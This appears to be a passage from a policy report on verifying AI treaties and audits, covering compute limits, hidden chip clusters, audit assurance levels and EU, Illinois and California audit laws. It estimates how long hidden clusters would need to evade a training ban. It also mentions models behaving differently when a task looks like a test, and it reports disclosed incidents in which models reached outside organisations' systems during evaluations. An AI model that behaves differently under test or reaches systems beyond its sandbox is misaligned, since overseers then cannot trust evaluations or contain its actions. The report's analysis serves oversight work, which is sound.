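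An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable estimate. At that rate, reaching the limit of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and could reach the limit that month only by concealing nearly all its work. A centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million, so it could conceal a banned run if its records left just 1 per cent of them unexplained.

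The largest declared sites are the hardest to clear by accounting alone. Power meters and other sensors would have to be extremely accurate, and inspectors would need secure computers to rerun confidential jobs. Scher and Thiergart call computers that both sides trust "a tall order". Baker and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by looking only for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, but at a site with 100,000 chips, a 1 per cent error could still hide work on 1,000 of them.

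Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that only produce text for users, so limiting the connections between chips could help limit training. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The slow links would be fast enough to carry the text but would make training across several groups very inefficient. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing anyone's code. However, this approach depends on current training methods, and developers are working on ways to train with less communication between chips.

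Usage records could also become harder to falsify. A chip could sign a record of its activity with a key that the chip's owner cannot read, and a tamper-evident seal would show whether someone had interfered with the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world. Analysts would still need to connect the recording to particular jobs and decide whether those jobs were lawful.

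Scher and colleagues try to avoid the argument over purpose that Foster left open in 1968. Under their draft, unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company could not defend a banned run by saying it was for medicine, unless it had an exemption. This makes violations much easier to judge, because inspectors need to establish only how much computing was done, not why. The rule is also harsh, because it leaves no obvious room for the innocent explanation that Carlson would allow a state with undeclared uranium.

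The draft also requires operators to switch off chips if inspectors cannot tell whether they are doing prohibited work. Inspectors then verify that the chips stay off, which is much easier to check. This rule gives operators a strong reason to cooperate, whereas the IAEA's doubts about Iran's uranium did not stop Iran from keeping it. The rule would also burden honest operators, and an intelligence agency might prefer to withdraw from the agreement rather than open its computers to inspection or turn them off. The draft therefore allows more limited access to sensitive facilities. Outsiders could end up with the least access to the places they suspect most, as with Russia's military laboratories.

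Monitoring can show that work is permitted without showing that it is safe. Baker and colleagues say that even if inspectors robustly verify how many operations went into a model, someone must separately establish that the limit on operations addresses the danger. Inference is a particular problem for the draft agreement because an existing model might help to design a better one without any banned training run. Scher and colleagues thought that models in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. They also warned that inference would become harder to monitor as models improved, so their assessment needs regular checking.

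### Sixteen chips and the five-year margin

The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because they would take so long to reach the ban:

time = 10²⁴ operations / (16 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second) ≈ 156 million seconds

That is about five years. Scher and colleagues get two years for the same cluster because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic and better use of the chips. Either figure makes a secret run of this size unattractive, though two years would not deter a patient government. The limit is the computing power of 16 H100s, whichever chips are used, so a faster chip does not loosen it.

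The margin is smaller for someone who starts with an existing model. For further training of models that predate the agreement, the draft sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations. An unmonitored cluster would reach that limit in about six months, or in less than 11 weeks on the faster assumptions. Many of these models are public, so a violator would not need to steal one.

Better algorithms also reduce the margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. The legal limit would stay at 10²⁴ operations, but after a year of such progress, a model as capable as one trained at that limit would need only a third as many. The table combines this with cluster size. It assumes that large clusters use their chips as efficiently as small ones, which somewhat overstates what large clusters can do.

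| H100s in a hidden cluster | Time with current algorithms | After one more year of progress | After two more years | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 20 months | 7 months | Two ordinary servers |
| 100 | 10 months | 3 months | 1 month | A container with ordinary cooling |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 days | 3 days | Cooling like a supermarket's |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 day | 8 hours | Unusual cooling equipment |

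Satellites are most reliable at finding clusters more than 600 times as large as the largest that may lawfully go unmonitored. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips falls between these sizes and could complete a banned run in a month. Satellites therefore cannot enforce the draft's limit, though they are useful for finding the largest sites. The agreement would depend mainly on sales records, cooperative police and informants.

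Several small clusters could also share the work. If ten clusters of 16 chips each could cooperate efficiently, they would need six months to do what would take one cluster five years. The draft forbids owners from linking clusters this way and restricts research on training across separate sites. But Scher and Thiergart thought that progress in such training might force inspectors to monitor even relatively small data centres.

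A higher limit would be much easier to verify. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set their bans at 10²⁷ operations. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach that, so inspectors could concentrate on sites large enough for satellites to see. But developers could then lawfully train much more powerful models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. The IAEA's critics similarly argued over whether 8 kg of plutonium was too generous a figure for one bomb, but those alternatives differed by a factor of eight at most, while the proposed training limits differ by a factor of a thousand.

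### How far the comparison with nuclear material holds

An AI chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work almost immediately, whereas reactor fuel needs further processing before it can go into a bomb, which takes time and may leave traces. A chip that has just finished a banned run looks like any other. If monitoring fails at a data centre, inspectors can recount the chips, as they can reweigh uranium, but they cannot determine what the chips did in the meantime unless someone kept trustworthy records. Continuity of knowledge would therefore matter even more than it does in nuclear safeguards.

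AI models also differ from nuclear material in that they can be copied. A theft of plutonium leaves less in the store, but copying a model leaves the original and every chip in place. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using the capable models that developers have already released. An agreement on chips could limit the creation of new models and how much work existing ones do, but inspectors could not collect every copy of a dangerous model as they collected South Africa's uranium.

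However, factories that make advanced chips are much harder to hide than a small centrifuge plant, and chips can help record their own use, which uranium cannot. Companies also typically replace AI chips after a few years, whereas plutonium stays usable in bombs for generations. If inspectors controlled all new production, a hidden stock of chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete, so mistakes in the first inventory would matter less over time. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors would then have to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began.

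That advantage holds only if algorithms do not improve faster than the chips wear out. The computation needed to train a model of a given capability, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, is falling by two-thirds every year. If this trend continued, in a little over four years a developer could match a model trained at the draft's 10²⁴ limit with only 10²² operations, the level below which nobody has to report anything. A hidden stock of chips would become more dangerous even as it aged. Governments could lower the limits to compensate, but they would then have to monitor smaller clusters and eventually home computers.

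Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. Most earlier arms control agreements did not depend on preventing people from developing better ideas, and chip monitoring can help enforce a research ban only where inspectors already have access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests checking training data and users' questions to AI models for signs of forbidden research, but acknowledges that such checks cannot rule out progress in small secret data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. They concede that a project using unconventional methods might need only a few people and commonly available computers.

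## What audits of AI developers could establish

Monitoring a developer's chips can show how much computing it did, but not how it tested the finished model, guarded it against theft or decided to release it. To learn those things, outsiders have to audit the company, comparing its statements with its records, its systems and what its staff say. Accountants have long audited company finances this way, and their profession has defined what a clean result means more exactly than the negotiators of the nuclear treaties did.

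### Limited and reasonable assurance

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose rules auditors follow in many countries, distinguishes two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, auditors mainly ask questions and compare figures. If they find no problem, they report that they saw nothing to suggest a material error in the statement they checked, meaning one large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on it. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to give an opinion that the statement is right in all material respects. The board calls this level high but not absolute, partly because auditors work from samples and people can forge documents.

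Suppose an AI company states that it tested every model it released in 2026 for dangerous capabilities before launch. For limited assurance, an auditor might read the testing policy, interview the people responsible and compare the company's list of releases with its list of test reports. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might also compile a separate list of releases from server logs, check the dates on the test files and rerun some of the tests. Neither audit would examine a powerful model that the company used internally and never released, because the company's statement covers only released models.

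Limited and reasonable assurance correspond only roughly to the IAEA's weaker and stronger conclusions about a state. The IAEA's conclusions differ in what they cover, whereas the audit opinions differ in how much evidence the auditor gathered. The IAEA's weaker conclusion covers declared material, which inspectors can count and weigh, so it often has better evidence behind it. The stronger conclusion is worded positively but rests on finding "no indication" of undeclared material, a phrase close to accountants' wording for limited assurance. Readers of an AI audit therefore need to know what it covers as well as how much assurance it provides.

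The level of assurance affects how much a clean report should reduce suspicion. Suppose, with invented figures, that limited assurance work would catch 30 per cent of material breaches and reasonable assurance work would catch 80 per cent. If the estimated probability of a material breach was 10 per cent before the audit, then by Bayes' rule a clean limited assurance report would lower it to about 7 per cent, and a clean reasonable assurance report would lower it to about 2 per cent.

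### Proposals for graded AI audits

AI auditing has no agreed equivalent of these two levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American organisation that promotes outside audits of AI companies, and his co-authors come from more than 20 other organisations.

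At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all leading developers. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to be audited at AAL-2 soon. Those auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the risks of the whole organisation. Nobody can yet audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons.

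At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could "rule out the possibility of materially significant deception" by the company. That is more than accountants promise with reasonable assurance, and more than nuclear inspectors achieved in Syria even with a cooperative government. A safer definition of AAL-4 would state how unlikely a successful deception would be.

The case for auditing whole companies is stronger. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor tests one component and draws a conclusion about the entire system or organisation. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request in a test while the company keeps the model's weights on a poorly protected server, which an auditor examining only the model would have no reason to check.

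Audit findings can also go out of date quickly. The IAEA can report on a calendar year because uranium in a sealed container changes little between visits, but a developer can alter a model or its safeguards overnight. Brundage and colleagues say a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want each finding to lapse once its conditions are no longer met. Periodic reviews could cover slow-moving matters such as governance, and automated monitoring could cover the rest.

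### Why a test can show presence more easily than absence

Much of the evidence in an AI audit comes from model evaluations, in which testers give a model tasks and score the results. If the model writes a working cyberattack, the testers know it can, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because they may have worded the request badly, given it too few tools or stopped too soon. The model may also respond differently when a task looks like a test.

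Even a perfectly realistic test leaves some uncertainty. If a model has a probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want to be 95 per cent confident can find the largest *p* that is still plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If all 300 attempts in a test fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent. That might be reassuring for a model that only a few researchers use, but at that rate a million attempts by the public could produce 10,000 successes. Testers could run more trials, but this would not help if the trials were unrealistic, because the estimate assumes that they resemble real use.

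Outsiders often cannot judge how realistic a published test was. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether unfavourable findings were softened or withheld. An auditor with access to the test records could check both. That would help establish what the testers did and found, which is easier than establishing that a model lacks a capability.

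### Incidents during evaluations

In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached outside organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations, in incidents dating back to April. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the end of September the company had reported four cases of models reaching third-party systems from test environments.

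These models were being tested when the incidents happened, so testing an activity does not ensure that anyone is watching all of it. People who design an evaluation usually decide in advance which result to score, and may overlook what a model does outside the task or on computers they did not mean it to use. An auditor who checked only whether the company had run its evaluations could have correctly reported that it had. To find the problem, the auditor would have needed to examine the network connections or the full record of the models' actions.

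Outsiders cannot tell from four known cases how often evaluations go wrong, because they do not know how many evaluations Anthropic ran or whether it found every incident. The disclosures are also evidence of Anthropic's openness. A company that searched its records less carefully might have found nothing to disclose and looked safer.

### How external auditors compare with tips

Financial auditing has a longer record, but it is hard to turn into a detection rate. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covered 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded their own employers. External audits first exposed only 2 per cent of the cases, while tips exposed 43 per cent, internal audits 15 per cent and reviews by managers 13 per cent.

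The 2 per cent figure is not the chance that an external audit will find a fraud. A colleague may report a theft before the auditors arrive. External auditors look mainly for material errors in financial statements, and only about 6 per cent of the ACFE cases involved fraud in those statements. Most were thefts of money or goods, many too small to matter to the accounts of a large company. The typical fraud exposed by external auditors cost more than twice as much as the typical fraud exposed by a tip.

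The survey also includes only frauds that somebody found and a member chose to submit, so audits detect a smaller share of all frauds than of those in the survey. It doesn't count people who stayed honest because they expected an audit.

The figures are better evidence of where to look for information. More than half the tips came from employees, who see things that a visiting auditor does not. If AI companies are similar, protecting staff who report problems may expose more violations than the annual audit does, and an audit without that protection would be much weaker.

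### The presumption in the EU AI Act

A law can give a favourable check more weight than it has as evidence. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does this with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a provider's system meets the legal requirements "to the extent that those standards cover" them, if the provider follows such a standard and the Commission has published its reference in the EU's official journal. The presumption applies to general-purpose models and to high-risk systems, such as some that employers use to select job applicants.

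Articles 53 and 55 give developers of general-purpose models another way to demonstrate compliance. Article 53 covers duties such as keeping technical documentation, and Article 55 adds duties to evaluate and reduce risks from the most powerful models. Until a harmonised standard is available, developers may rely on an approved code of practice to show that they meet these duties. The wording for codes is weaker, because the articles use the phrase "presumption of conformity" only for harmonised standards. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

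An authority can overcome the presumption by showing that the provider did not follow the standard, in which case the presumption never arose, or that the system breaks a requirement even though the provider followed the standard. For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself. The Commission can also withdraw or restrict the reference to a poor standard, which removes or narrows the presumption for everyone who relied on it.

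Suppose a standard requires developers to test a model's resistance to 1,000 known attacks, and a model passes. The authority would have to presume that the model meets the requirement the test covers. If the authority's own experts then got past the safeguards with a simple new attack, it could cite that result as evidence that the model was not secure enough. The presumption determines who must produce evidence first, much as it would in nuclear law, but the authority can still investigate.

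The presumption of conformity that comes from applying harmonised standards can take the place of an outside check rather than follow from one. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems assess their own conformity. Providers of certain biometric systems may choose to do the same if they have fully applied harmonised standards, but must otherwise go to an outside body.

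### What the Illinois and California laws let an audit prove

Illinois has gone further than the EU in requiring audits, but it gives the results less legal force. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. From 2028, each must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote in July that no other AI law in the United States required a third-party audit.

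The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act's provisions on frameworks, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work. This is an improvement, but the company writes the framework and chooses the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, so it can set them too high and still pass the audit by following them.

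The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards but does not specify whether they must provide limited or reasonable assurance. A statement that a company "substantially complied" sounds like reasonable assurance, and readers will have to check the auditor's description of the method to see whether the work supports it. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details from the published report, so that description may be incomplete.

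The act does not make a clean audit a defence. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, whatever its auditor said. People harmed by a model keep any rights they have under other laws, but they cannot sue for a breach of this act. An audit might still help a developer indirectly, because the act excuses a misleading safety statement made reasonably and in good faith, and the developer could cite a favourable audit as evidence of both.

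The act would also probably not require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" if a model entered another company's systems during a test and nobody was injured. The definition requires physical injury, harm from a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. An annual audit would then be one of the few ways outsiders could learn of incidents like those Anthropic disclosed voluntarily.

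California considered giving audited companies much more protection. As first proposed, SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that certification would provide a "powerful affirmative defense" against some civil claims, and the bill tracker BillTrack50 summarised it as a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. A later version would have created one set of standards for legal compliance and a stricter set for advanced safety, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

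GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026. Under it, the state will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. The law contains neither the presumption nor the two sets of standards. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failure to meet such a standard does not by itself create liability, so an audit cannot settle the case for either side.

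The governor signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Their reports must list anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, along with material gaps in their evidence or access. This disclosure rule is the most useful one in the three state laws for judging how much a clean result establishes. Licensed accountants may instead follow their profession's attestation standards, which already distinguish examinations (reasonable assurance) from reviews (limited assurance).

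| Law | Does it require an outside audit? | Legal effect of a favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only for some high-risk systems | Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption that an authority can rebut |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year for large developers from 2028 | None stated |
| California SB 813 | No | Relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, but not conclusive |
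| California AB 1405 | No, but it regulates auditors from 2029 | None stated |

### The White House Accord and the evaluator pledges

Six companies also promised to accept outside checks without a law requiring them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the one-page document is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

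Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and to prevent them from entering technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator will each check that the controls work. Both will report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and sets no testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards.

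The outside assessor has to judge whether controls are "operating as intended", so, as in Illinois, weak controls could pass if they worked as the company designed them. The accord's commitments also do not include publishing the assessor's report. The public might learn only that a company had hired an auditor, which is almost no evidence about what the auditor found. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as writing that the commitments should give people "more confidence" that the technology will work as intended. Until outsiders see some results, that confidence has to come mostly from trust in the signatories.

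Earlier in the month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to commit his company to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. Evaluators who work inside a company could follow a model through training and ask about a failed test the same day, which would give them something like the continuity of knowledge that nuclear inspectors get from seals and cameras. They could also grow too close to the people they are assessing. The value of the pledges will depend on what evaluators may see, whether they may publish it and whether the company can send them away.

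### Whether an audit should create a presumption

Supporters of a presumption argue that a company takes a risk when it invites auditors in, because they may find something embarrassing and a claimant's lawyers may later use their report in court. If a clean result earns no legal benefit, a cautious company may prefer not to be audited. A presumption rewards companies for opening their records and tells them in advance what the law expects. It also helps insurers and customers, who cannot inspect a developer themselves. Pillsbury similarly presented the original SB 813 as a way to reduce regulatory uncertainty and encourage responsible innovation.

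Opponents reply that offering protection in court as a reward changes what companies want from an audit. A developer that needs a certificate to get that protection has reason to choose the most lenient auditor and the narrowest scope, and auditors who depend on its fees have reason to go along. The United States created a public body to oversee company auditors in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed despite years of clean audit opinions. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, and rules that stop companies from picking whichever auditor will favour them.

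The new state laws only partly address this objection. Illinois and California both forbid payments that depend on an audit's result, but the developer can still choose and pay the auditor. Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The signed law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers.

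A presumption is also harder to justify in a lawsuit than in routine supervision, because a lawsuit begins after something has gone wrong, and a certificate that was fairly reassuring before an accident can be much less so afterwards. As an invented example, suppose that 20 per cent of developers are careless, and that audits pass 60 per cent of careless developers and 95 per cent of careful ones. Careless developers then make up about 14 per cent of those that pass. If they are five times as likely as careful ones to cause a serious accident, they make up about 44 per cent of those that pass and then cause one.

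California's final rule for lawsuits fits this reasoning better than its first proposal, which would have made an audit an automatic defence. Under the final rule, a judge or jury can give a thorough audit much more weight than a superficial one. Companies lose some certainty, but they can regain part of it by choosing an audit with a wide scope and reasonable assurance, which would be more persuasive in court.

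A rebuttable presumption is easier to defend for routine supervision, where a regulator cannot examine every company closely and an error may still be correctable. The EU's version has the advantage of covering only what the standard covers. But a regulator can rebut the presumption only by finding contrary evidence, and the developer holds most of that evidence. The regulator therefore needs strong powers to obtain documents and test models, and staff with the time and skill to use them. Without these, it would have little chance of discovering that a developer that looked compliant had broken the rules.
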